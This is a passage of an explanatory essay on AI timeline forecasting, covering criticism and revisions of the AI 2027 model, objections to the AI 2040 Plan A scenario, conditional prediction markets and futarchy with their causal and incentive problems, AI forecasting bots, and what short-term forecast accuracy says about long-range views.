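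They still disagree with titotal about whether such models are worth using. He thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The authors reply that the alternative is relying on intuition alone. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AGI won't arrive too soon, even if they never estimate when it will. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the technical criticism but finds titotal much too confident about this philosophical point. Both sides recommend plans that would work for many possible AGI arrival dates, so their practical advice is closer than the tone of the exchange suggests.

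### Criticism, remodelling and events

On 31 December 2025 the authors replaced both versions of the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than before. With Lifland's median settings and accelerating growth in both models, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The authors divide those five years roughly as follows:

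| Change to the model | Years later |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 |
| New estimates of the model's inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | 1 |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 |

The bug that titotal found accounts for part of the first row. The rest comes from a less optimistic way of estimating how much AI helps researchers, and from correcting the authors' unwitting assumption that discoveries don't get harder as the easy ones run out. Events clearly account for about 0.6 years of the five, because time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. The authors write that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

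Several newspapers reported that an AI expert had delayed his prediction of doom. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that reporters had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. This made the change look bigger than it was. From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

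Their own beliefs also changed by different amounts than the model's output did. In April 2025, Lifland's personal median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the estimate from either version of the model, partly because he suspected the model had faults he hadn't found. The critics' corrections moved the simpler version's estimate to November 2029, close to what he already believed.

The reasons that the forecasters gave for their main revisions were:

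| Date | Revision | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI moves from 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
| During 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder moves to 2029 | Better models, and slightly slower progress than expected |
| November 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI moves to 2035 | Early results from the new model |
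| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for automated coding move about 1.5 years earlier | Time horizons doubling every 4 months instead of 5.5, and impressive coding agents |
| April 2026 | FutureSearch's median for a superhuman coder moves from 2032 to 2031 | Advances in AI's hacking ability, and conflict between the US government and an AI company |

Criticism influenced some of the 2025 revisions, but it is unclear how much, because the authors list several causes without weighing them. They made the April 2026 revisions in response to events. FutureSearch says the authors drifted towards its forecast in 2025 and then "snapped back". They did drift, but they attribute this to their models and to slow progress, not to FutureSearch's arguments about commercial priorities or government.

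In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published another update, with slightly earlier dates and two new methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They also specified that their forecasts now assume AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible, with no government holding it back. Their earlier forecasts had been ambiguous about this, so part of any difference between the old and new dates may come from the clarified assumption rather than a change in their views.

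### A paid critic of Plan A

For *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project hired a consultant who worked part-time for about a year, mostly criticising drafts and suggesting improvements. The authors addressed some of the objections and asked the consultant to publish the rest at the launch in July 2026. They did not review the text beforehand. The consultant disclosed the payment and warned readers not to treat the criticism as fully unbiased.

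One objection is that Plan A mixes a forecast with a recommendation. In its story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over to them in 2040. A reader can't tell whether Plan A recommends such a quick handover or treats anything slower as politically impossible. The consultant would prefer a far slower one, because most people couldn't understand the change and consent to it so quickly. The consultant also doubts that anyone wants the "five centuries in five years" of progress that Plan A promises. Presenting all this as a good future might make better ones look unrealistic.

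The consultant had advised the authors to remove every date after the US-China treaty, because the pace afterward would depend on alignment research and on what citizens voted for. They kept the dates and put one in the title. A commenter replied that appendices discuss which policies are desirable and which are merely plausible, and that a supplement covers the handover. Those help careful readers, but many people will hear only that the plan is to give AIs power by 2040. The authors had foreseen this problem when they listed the drawbacks of scenario scrutiny.

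The consultant also questions the assumption that the two countries will race unless a treaty with inspections stops them. AI might cause so much trouble at home that both governments become cautious long before superintelligence. Republicans already fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear the companies' owners, and Chinese leaders fear losing control of their population. If influential people keep describing a race as the default, they may help start one. A treaty imposed from the top could also let leaders gain power over their own citizens, which makes this objection closer to the example claim than the consultant's others.

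If the consultant is right, Plan A has trouble meeting its authors' own test of equilibrium, because it gives too little weight to the incentives of parties, voters and companies inside each country. The story also exempts the United States from following its incentives, as Alexander has explained. That is defensible in a recommendation addressed to the United States, but the plan still requires someone there to want to carry it out.

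Kokotajlo replied that he was generally sympathetic to the consultant's criticisms. On 5 August, four weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic AI regulation. The project may already have been working on these proposals, so the criticism didn't necessarily prompt them.

He was much less sympathetic to the charge that Plan A accepts a sudden leap in AI's abilities too uncritically. The consultant's argument starts from the gap between AI's test scores and its effects on society. Someone who had seen today's scores ten or twenty years ago would probably have expected AI to hold great political power, or at least to have eliminated a large share of office jobs. Neither had happened by July 2026, so anyone who predicts a leap in AI's power should explain why the gap won't persist. The gap may exist because AI depends more on memorised material than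 people do, or because a few slow steps hold up the whole economy. The consultant's favourite explanation is that large numbers of clever workers can fail to build on one another's results, as psychologists did before many of their findings failed to replicate.

Kokotajlo pointed out that he had published predictions about AI and its effects since 2021, with errors in both directions, and that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argued that companies' use of AI to speed up their own research is having a real effect, probably the most important one. Another commenter thought the gap was mostly an illusion, arguing that people who had known only that AI could reliably do three-hour programming tasks would have predicted roughly the revenue that AI companies now earn, and none of the dramatic outcomes. In this commenter's view, the only surprise was that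 narrow systems could pass difficult exams. The consultant answered that these systems are far more general than the ones people used to call narrow, and had still not transformed the world.

Kokotajlo's record is good evidence that he can predict the next few years of AI, but weaker evidence about the leap, which would come after the period his record covers. The consultant admits not knowing exactly where the two views differ, and offers the possible explanations only as hypotheses. It would be more useful next for both to say what they expect to see in the year or two before a leap, if one is coming.

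### What the reviews corrected and what they left alone

The reviews of *AI 2027* are an unusually clear example of criticism correcting errors. Someone noticed faulty lines of code that had shifted the program's answer by nine months, and was paid for finding them. Agreement was possible because Lifland and his coauthors could rerun the program and see that it didn't do what he had intended. Claims about the relationship between the United States and China can't be tested this way.

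The errors were in the timetable for automating programming, and fixing them did not change the account of society after AGI. Much of the most careful criticism focused on the timeline model, which had taken about a twentieth of the effort spent on the scenario. One author wished that more of it had dealt with the story itself. Critics may have preferred the model partly because they could prove mistakes in its equations, data and code, which they could not do with the scenario's politics.

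It's too early to know whether the corrections made the forecasts more accurate, since even the earliest forecast date is still in the future. A valid correction can also make a forecast worse if the error was cancelling out another one. Something like this happened when the authors fixed the bug in the speed of research and compared the model with AI's past progress. The accelerating curve fitted the data better than before, but the exponential curve fitted the earliest measurements worse, because the bug had been offsetting a doubling time that was too short for those years.

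The choice of critics makes this problem worse. Suppose a model contains eight errors, four that each make its date a year too early and four that each make it a year too late. The errors cancel, so the model correctly gives 2032. Its critics all expect AI to arrive later, so they look hardest at the assumptions that make the date earlier. They find three of the errors that made the date too early and one that made it too late. Fixing all four changes the date to 2034, which is two years too late even though every correction was valid.

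Nobody has shown that this happened to *AI 2027*. Still, FutureSearch and titotal both argued mainly for slower progress, and events in 2026 then moved the forecasts toward faster progress. Mistakes that make dates too late are also common enough to be worth looking for. The AI Futures Project mentions Tom Davidson's older model of AI progress, in which correcting some important inputs would move the median from about 2040 to about 2030. An organiser could recruit one group of critics who think a forecast is too early and another who think it is too late, which the organisers of Team B did not do.

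The authors invited FutureSearch and named it as a co-author of the timeline forecast, and they were paying the consultant. Neither fact shows that these critics held back, and the consultant's published objections are not gentle. But the published list contains only objections the authors had not resolved, so outsiders can't use it to judge what a year of paid criticism changed.

The most useful technical review came from somebody the authors hadn't chosen, which supports open invitations, but such invitations are unreliable. Another reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, also looked at the simulation code and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed most of the other problems. A $500 reward is little pay for a thorough review, which can take weeks, so the result depends on whether a persistent volunteer with the right skills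 turns up.

Critics can also share the authors' assumptions. FutureSearch disagreed about the inputs but built its forecast on the same models and METR's measurements, so faults in either could affect its later date too. Even titotal, who questioned nearly everything about the curves, used METR's data as his main standard of comparison. A reader of the authors' December reply raised a more basic doubt, that today's kind of AI may need at least one more breakthrough before it can pursue goals over long periods. Correcting the model's equations could not resolve this doubt. Nobody can date such a breakthrough by extending a trend, and the need for one would make the range of possible dates much wider. Kokotajlo had considered similar limits, such as AI's difficulty in learning continually from experience, and thought that companies might automate AI research without overcoming them.

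The consultant challenged basic assumptions about the race, the handover and the leap in abilities. The authors published the challenge but kept the assumptions, and they may have been right to. Readers could judge this better if scenario writers published a log of the objections they received, with what they changed and why they rejected the rest. For Plan A, such a log would cover a year of work by someone who read the drafts closely and disagreed with much of them.

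## Prediction markets on conditional questions

The consultant disagrees with Plan A about what a chip treaty between the United States and China would lead to. A conditional prediction market would let both sides bet on the outcome, and it would refund all bets if the two countries never signed. Nobody would have to choose the critics, because anyone who thought the price was wrong could profit by correcting it.

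### How a refund produces a probability

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a 70% chance expects to gain by buying below 70 cents or selling above it, so the price comes to reflect how likely traders collectively think the event is.

A conditional market adds a refund. Suppose a contract costs p and pays $1 if AI causes a disaster by 2040, on condition that the two countries sign a treaty by 2030. If they don't sign, the platform returns p to the buyer. The buyer's average profit is then

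P(treaty) × [P(disaster | treaty) − p].

If traders don't mind risk and lose nothing by waiting, the price p should settle near the probability of a disaster given a treaty, because traders can expect to profit by buying below that probability or selling above it. The chance of a treaty changes the size of the expected profit but not whether there is one.

In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University describes a version without refunds. His example splits a dollar into two claims, one worth $1 if American troops move and the other if they stay. A trader can swap the first claim for claims that pay only if troops move and war follows. The exchange rate gives the probability of war if troops move. If the troops stay, the claims on both sides of the swap are worthless, but the trader gets the dollar back from the other claim.

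### Hanson's case for governing by price

A decision market runs one conditional market for each option. Once somebody has chosen an option, the organiser cancels all trades on the others (*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, 2024). Hanson wants to run governments this way, under a system he calls futarchy. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected welfare.

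In *Futarchy*, Hanson attributes much of the difference in wealth between countries to harmful policies that well-informed people had opposed beforehand. He thinks putting those people in charge wouldn't work, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A market pays people who know something and takes money from people who wrongly think they do, until they stop betting. Hanson also thinks anyone can tell a rich, satisfied country from a poor, miserable one afterwards. Gross domestic product may be a good enough measure, and representatives could add happiness, health, inequality, leisure and the environment.

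He points out that racetrack odds predict races better than racing experts do, and that orange juice futures predict the weather better than official forecasts do. Betting markets have also beaten opinion polls on American elections and Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. All of these bets settled soon and were about what would happen, not what a policy would change.

*Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) considers thirty-three problems in designing futarchy, which Hanson calls untried. He has also suggested smaller uses, described in notes published by Open Philanthropy. An aid organisation could use conditional markets to pick the water projects with the largest predicted fall in deaths, and traders could bet on the share prices of large companies if their chief executives leave.

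Separating values from beliefs would be harder after AGI. A country whose citizens live well but have no say in government would score highly on any measure that leaves out political influence. Mara and Tom would have to agree on whether to include political influence before a market could help them.

### A useless policy that looks effective

Take the remedy that the think tank proposed for the example claim, giving every citizen shares in AI companies. The numbers here are invented. Institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong ones adopt the policy 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. Citizens keep their influence 70% of the time under strong institutions and 30% of the time under weak ones, whether or not they get the shares. In 100 such countries, the results would on average be:

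| | Countries | Citizens keep their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong institutions, policy adopted | 40 | 28 |
| Weak institutions, policy adopted | 10 | 3 |
| Strong institutions, policy rejected | 10 | 7 |
| Weak institutions, policy rejected | 40 | 12 |

The policy has no effect, but citizens keep their influence in 31 of the 50 countries that adopt it and in 19 of the 50 that reject it. A contract that pays if citizens keep their influence should therefore trade at 62 cents in the market for adoption and 38 cents in the market for rejection, a gap of 24 points.

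Better-informed traders would not remove the gap. A trader who knows that the policy is useless and sells the adoption contract at 50 cents loses an average of 12 cents whenever the bet stands. Even a mildly harmful policy would look beneficial from the prices. If the shares lowered the chance of keeping influence by 10 points in every country, the adoption price would fall only to 52 cents, still well above 38 cents.

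The general objection runs as follows:

1. Because of the refunds, traders estimate how often citizens keep their influence in the cases where a government adopts the policy, P(influence | adopt).
2. A government that is deciding needs to know how often citizens would keep their influence if it adopted the policy whatever its circumstances. Statisticians write this as P(influence | do(adopt)).
3. The two probabilities can differ when something else affects both the decision and the outcome, as the strength of institutions does in the example. Statisticians call this a confounder.
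4. Governments adopt policies for reasons, and those reasons often have some bearing on the outcome.
5. The gap between the two prices is therefore often a poor measure of what the policy does, however honest and well informed the traders are.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. Hanson and his critics disagree about how often the problem is serious, and whether a better-designed market can avoid it.

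### From Anders_H to Dynomight

Hanson discussed the problem in a talk in October 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. Several bloggers later raised it independently. The blogger Dynomight, quoted in Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), credits Anders_H with essentially the same point in 2015, and two others with it in 2017 and 2021. Anders_H gave the traders in his example complete information, so that any error had to come from what the contracts paid for.

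*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) compares conditional markets to observational studies in medicine. Suppose traders think emissions are more likely to rise if countries sign a climate treaty. The treaty might raise emissions, or rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding a treaty. The prices would look the same in both cases.

Dynomight also used a real market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. The market put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices on the site implied 5.4% if it didn't. The obvious explanation for the gap is that NATO and Russian planes would clash, but traders might also have reasoned that leaders who declared a no-fly zone would be aggressive enough to send tanks as well.

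Dynomight's 2025 essay on futarchy's "fundamental flaw" argues that the problem remains even if prices determine the decision. In its example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Traders don't know at first which side coin B lands on, but some of them might work it out before trading ends.

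Coin A has the better chance of landing heads, but B is the better bet. Someone who buys B wins if it turns out to be an always-heads coin, because its price goes up and the organiser flips it. If it turns out to be an always-tails coin, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up a market like this and added a rule that, a day before trading ended, everyone would learn which kind of coin B was. B rose to about 90%, according to the Manifold newsletter article *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

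Prices did point to the right coin by the time trading closed, because everyone then knew what B was. Dynomight therefore proposed a second version, in which a random draw each day might end trading or reveal the coin, with equal chances. If the draw ends trading first, a buyer of B at price u has a 59% chance of winning $1. If it reveals the coin first, the buyer wins when it is an always-heads coin and gets a refund otherwise. The fair price then satisfies

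½(0.59 − u) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − u) = 0,

which gives 74 cents. Choosing B costs only one percentage point here, but the mistake can be larger. If the chance that B always lands heads were 45%, the same calculation would give 62 cents, so the market would still choose B over a coin that is 15 points better.

Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices. He says the bias occurs only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide, so he recommends avoiding that sequence.

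### Letting the price decide

Hanson's main remedy is to base the decision on market prices at a time announced in advance. In the example of the citizens' shares, a government would promise to adopt the policy if the contract conditional on adoption had the higher price at noon on a certain day. Strong institutions could then make adoption more likely only through information that traders already had and had included in both prices. The two contracts should each trade at about 50 cents, correctly indicating that the policy has no effect.

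If the government wants to make the decision itself, Hanson would let insiders trade so that the prices reflect what they know. When the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market before each point when a decision could be made and include waiting as an option. In the coin example, traders would choose between A, B and waiting to learn more.

Hanson also thinks serious bias is rare. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he draws an oval in which each point is a possible pair of share prices for a company, one with its chief executive and one without. If the board knows the exact point and traders don't, market prices can wrongly indicate that the company should keep the executive. Hanson built that case to be as bad as possible, and prices indicate the right decision for most of the other ovals he draws. But this shows only that the problem is rare among his drawings, which aren't a sample of the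 situations real boards and governments face.

Always adopting the option with the highest price also lets traders profit from manipulation, because bets on every other option are cancelled. Suppose a trader knows that citizens have an 80% chance of keeping their influence under policy X and a 60% chance under policy Y. The current prices are 79 cents for X and 30 cents for Y. Honest trading in X earns a cent per contract. But if the trader buys Y until it reaches 59 cents and sells X until it falls to 58, the government adopts Y. The Y contracts are worth up to 30 cents more than the trader paid, and the platform cancels the losing sales of X. Other traders might push the prices back, but whoever trades last has the advantage.

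*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that such incentives exist in certain decision markets, even for a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy. Traders who do have a stake are a bigger danger. A contractor, for example, may gain more from having its proposal accepted than it loses by propping up the price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that, with the defences its author knows of, organisations that run on cryptocurrency still need people to screen proposals before trading starts. Those reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block their rivals', so futarchy would again depend on trusting a few officials. One reader replied that token holders would punish an abusive proposal more heavily than this analysis assumes, because accepting one would suggest that more will follow.

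### Deciding by lottery some of the time

Chen and colleagues showed that honest forecasting can be a trader's best strategy if every option has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how the organiser can achieve this by paying more on options that are unlikely to be chosen, so that an option with a one-in-ten chance pays ten times as much when it is chosen. The trader who pushed down the price of X would then sometimes have to pay out on those sales, at a multiple that makes the manipulation unprofitable.

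*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out the drawback that the decision-maker must sometimes pick an option with a worse forecast. Dynomight suggests using a 20-sided die to limit how often this happens. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the government does what it likes. On a 20, the bets stand and the government decides by flipping a coin. Both prices in the shares example would be 50 cents, because the strength of institutions has no effect on a coin flip. The government would have to act against its own judgement about once in 40 decisions.

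Randomising some decisions may be acceptable for an aid organisation with a hundred small projects. Dynomight proposes something similar for research, in which a funder opens markets on the results of a hundred expensive trials, runs five chosen at random, and uses the prices for the rest to choose more to run. Randomising is much less attractive for a treaty between nuclear powers or a permanent transfer of power to machines, and Dynomight hopes NATO won't decide on a no-fly zone this way.

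Since randomly adopting policies is expensive, Hanson would instead randomly reject 5% of the changes that a market had approved. A commenter on his proposal asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the shares example suggests that they would. If governments randomly rejected 5% of the policies they were about to adopt, the price of a contract covering every rejection would rise only from 38 cents to 39. A contract covering only the random rejections would trade at 62 cents, the same as the adoption contract, and correctly show no effect. However, only one case in 40 would settle those bets.

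Other fixes come from statistics. With separate markets for strong and weak institutions, the price would be the same under either decision, at 70 cents if institutions are strong and 30 cents if they are weak. But somebody would have to define "strong" beforehand and think of every other confounder, and each new yes-or-no factor doubles the number of markets. Making the decision well before the outcome ensures that the outcome didn't cause the decision, but hidden confounders remain. Hanson has suggested betting on what happens after very close elections, where the winner is almost random, but few decisions about AI are made in a similarly random way.

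### Bets that settle in 2045

Suppose a contract will pay $1 in 15 years if an event happens, and the event has a 60% chance. At 5% interest, that contract is worth about 29 cents today (0.60 / 1.05¹⁵), so a trader who is sure of the 60% should not pay more than that. The platform also holds a seller's money for 15 years, so selling is worthwhile only above about 81 cents. Between 29 and 81 cents, a trader who knows the true probability has no reason to correct the price.

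Refunds make the range wider. The table assumes that the platform returns the money after 15 years without interest if the condition fails.

| Chance that the condition occurs | A trader who believes 60% buys only below | and sells only above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 cents | 81 cents |
| 50% | 19 cents | 87 cents |
| 10% | 5 cents | 97 cents |

When a market's condition has a 10% chance of being met, almost any price can persist. The Manifold newsletter raises the same problem with a hypothetical market on which candidate is more likely to start a war by 2030, since traders could instead earn 4% in a savings account.

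Platforms could solve most of this by investing the stakes in bonds or shares and passing on the returns. But an unlikely condition would still make research unprofitable. A trader who discovers that a price is 10 cents too low earns an average of only one cent per contract if there is a 90% chance of a refund. Many questions about society after AGI have several conditions, such as AGI by 2035, no war and a particular tax, so almost all bets on them would end in refunds.

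Prediction markets can underprice futures in which winners can't collect or spend their winnings. Someone who bets on human extinction loses the stake if humanity survives and can't spend the winnings if it doesn't, so the price will be too low however likely extinction is. The example claim has a milder form of this problem, because if citizens lose their influence over government, courts may be unwilling to make the platform pay those who predicted it. Money may also be worth less to the winners in some futures. If AI makes nearly everything cheap, an extra dollar buys little that its owner lacks, so traders will pay less for contracts that pay out in that future.

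The contract's wording may also stop capturing what the bettors meant. Mara and Tom planned to count how often governments that lose elections leave office. By 2045 there might still be elections and changes of government, but with AI companies making every important decision beforehand. The contract would pay Tom, and Mara would say that it had measured the wrong thing. A market conditional on AGI has the same problem, because people may not agree on whether anyone has built it. Such problems arise even over short periods. The Manifold newsletter gives the hypothetical example of a market on war with Venezuela whose rules count an attack on any ship that has left the country.

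### Paying people before the answer is known

Traders don't have to hold a contract until it settles. Someone who buys at 30 cents could sell at 40 cents next year if others come to agree with them. This makes distant questions more attractive, if prices respond sensibly to news. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well people or AI systems find informative questions, compares a market's price before and after a smaller question resolves. Its prices passed several checks for unbiased updating, meaning that the later price equaled the earlier one on average. Markets could therefore show how much an event changed people's views, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asks people to predict that change.

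The benchmark's caveats matter more for distant questions. Several events may move a price at once, and traders may react before the official answer. In a market with little money, the price may not reflect anyone's real belief. A market can also pass a test for unbiased updating without being accurate, for example by staying at 50% for twenty years.

Another fix is to pay forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so nobody has to wait for the event. *Carroll Mechanisms* discusses a design of this kind for outcomes that no one can verify. It concludes that such a market rewards honesty only if the participants have a common prior, meaning they would all agree if they had the same information.

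The two camps on AI risk show little sign of meeting that requirement. In 2023 they shared their arguments for eight weeks and still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. A sceptic whose pay depended on matching a group of worried forecasters would earn the most by imitating them, so the market price would show what forecasters expected one another to say. That price could help test whether each side understands the other, but it wouldn't show who is right.

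Comparing two prices is more robust than relying on either one alone. If the contracts conditional on adopting and on rejecting a policy last equally long and their conditions are equally likely, interest should distort both prices by similar amounts, so the difference between them may still be informative. The comparison doesn't help when one condition is much less likely than the other, and it doesn't correct for confounding.

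### What markets have done so far

Ordinary prediction markets do reasonably well on short-term questions, though their prices aren't perfect. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) checked 178 resolved markets on Polymarket, a large betting site. In the 160 markets with prices up to about 55 cents, 60 events would have happened if the prices had been accurate, but only 50 did. This fits a well-known tendency for traders to overpay for unlikely outcomes, but according to the paper, 178 markets are too few to establish it. Hanson acknowledges the same bias where trading is expensive, and adds that prices may swing too much over long periods.

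Conditional markets have much less of a track record. In the mid-2000s, Ford used them to predict how customers would respond to possible car features if the company tested those features in conventional market research. Ford changed the market's design partway through because settling the bets would have shown traders which features it had tested and how well they did. Companies that want advice on secret plans will often have this problem.

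Most current use of conditional markets is in cryptocurrency. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026 by Galaxy, a firm that invests in the industry, counts 22 organisations whose decision markets govern $50.5 million in total. These cases show that people will trade in such markets and carry out the results. The amount of money involved doesn't show whether the decisions were better than those a vote or a manager would have produced.

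Manifold's users also tried futarchy at rock paper scissors. A user called Tumbles fixed a move in advance each round, and traders bet on which reply would give Manifold the best chance of winning the match. Manifold played the reply with the highest price and won four rounds to three. This is very little evidence that futarchy works, since someone choosing at random would win half of such matches, and the newsletter doesn't present it as strong evidence.

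On 31 August, Webster (2026), in *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*, announced a regulated prediction market on how AI affects people and businesses, run by the publisher PYMNTS and the trading company Crypto.com. The announcement does not show how much people trade in the market, and a price set by a few small bets is little better than a few people's opinions. No market about society after AGI, conditional or otherwise, has resolved.

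### Cheap forecasts from AI

AI systems can now supply forecasts without anyone having to bet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
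|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. He notes that hiring a team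 of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

Cheap forecasts from bots would remove several obstacles that markets face. A bot doesn't need interest on its stake, a refund or a court to enforce its winnings. It can answer a question about an unlikely condition as readily as one about next month, and it can fill in every combination of answers in a conditional tree, which people find tiring. Mara could also ask it what would happen if a government adopted the share policy because of a coin flip, and no trader would have to wait for a government to flip the coin.

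But someone still has to judge whether the answer is good. Alexander lists two open problems for AI forecasting: conditional questions, and how far AI's success carries over to other unusual kinds of question. His earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a forecaster's score means little unless compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions. On society in 2045, a bot could at best match people whose skill at such questions nobody has measured. Bots may also learn from many of the same books and arguments, so agreement among a hundred bots could be weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred traders who had each found different information.

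A bot can confuse correlation with causation too. If Mara asks only how often citizens keep their influence in countries that adopt the policy, 62% is the correct answer, but she would be wrong to treat it as a recommendation. Researchers could find out fairly soon how well AI answers the causal version of such questions by having it predict the results of randomised trials before anyone runs them.

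## What early outcomes say about long-range views

People with views about 2045 also make predictions about next year, which can be checked much sooner. If one camp kept being right about the next few years, people would naturally trust it more about later decades. By the end of 2026, enough predictions about AI had come due for researchers to start checking whether such trust is justified.

### What the inference needs

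Suppose Mara and Tom, who disagree about the example claim, both predicted in 2025 how long a programming task AI could complete by the end of 2026, and Mara was much closer. Her success supports her view of 2045 only if four things are true:

1. She was skilful and not just lucky.
2. Her prediction came from the same beliefs as her view of 2045. If she copied it from a trend line, the trend line deserves the credit.
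3. The outcome was more likely on her view than on Tom's.
4. The knowledge that helped her with 2026 also helps with 2045. She may understand computing power very well and know little about how governments treat citizens whose work they no longer need.

Bayes' rule shows why the two views must have predicted different things:

odds on Mara's view afterwards = odds before × P(outcome | Mara's view) / P(outcome | Tom's view)

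An onlooker who considers Mara's and Tom's views equally likely, then sees an outcome twice as likely on Mara's view as on Tom's, should raise the probability of her view from 50% to 67%. If the outcome was equally likely on both views, the onlooker learns nothing about 2045 from it, however hard it was to predict.

The two rival scenario teams looked for strong near-term disagreements in 2025 and found none. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* still expects plenty of evidence for one side or the other before strong AGI arrives, but he worries that none of it may be obvious enough to make people change their minds.

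### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament, where experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's forecasts, were known. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

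| What AI achieved | Chance experts gave it | Chance superforecasters gave it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
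| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply, making the outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models could have raised all four results together. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to three. Either way, the outcomes support the experts' view of how fast AI improves, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will kill anyone.

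Experts in climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and in this field that made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

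The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. All the groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

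The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The dispute over AGI is largely about whether a trend will break, and such questions are a poor test of that because someone who always predicts the trend will continue will score well every year until it breaks.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about the long term. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

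### How much 38 questions can show

Skill at short-run questions may be unrelated to judgement about 2100, or the 38 questions may measure that skill too poorly to reveal a connection.

If 38 independent events each have an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% every time still has about a one-in-five chance of getting a better Brier score than one who says 80%. This happens if 28 or fewer of the events occur. The better forecaster would need roughly 170 such events to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. The tournament's questions also overlap, as the four about AI do, so they provide less information than 38 independent ones.

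Noise in the scores also weakens the correlations that researchers observe. If only a share r of the variation in people's scores reflects real skill, researchers should expect to observe the true correlation multiplied by √r. For example, if the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3 and r is 0.4, they should expect to observe about 0.19, which would fall just short of statistical significance in a sample of 100 people. The tournament's result is therefore good evidence against a strong correlation but weak evidence against a modest one.

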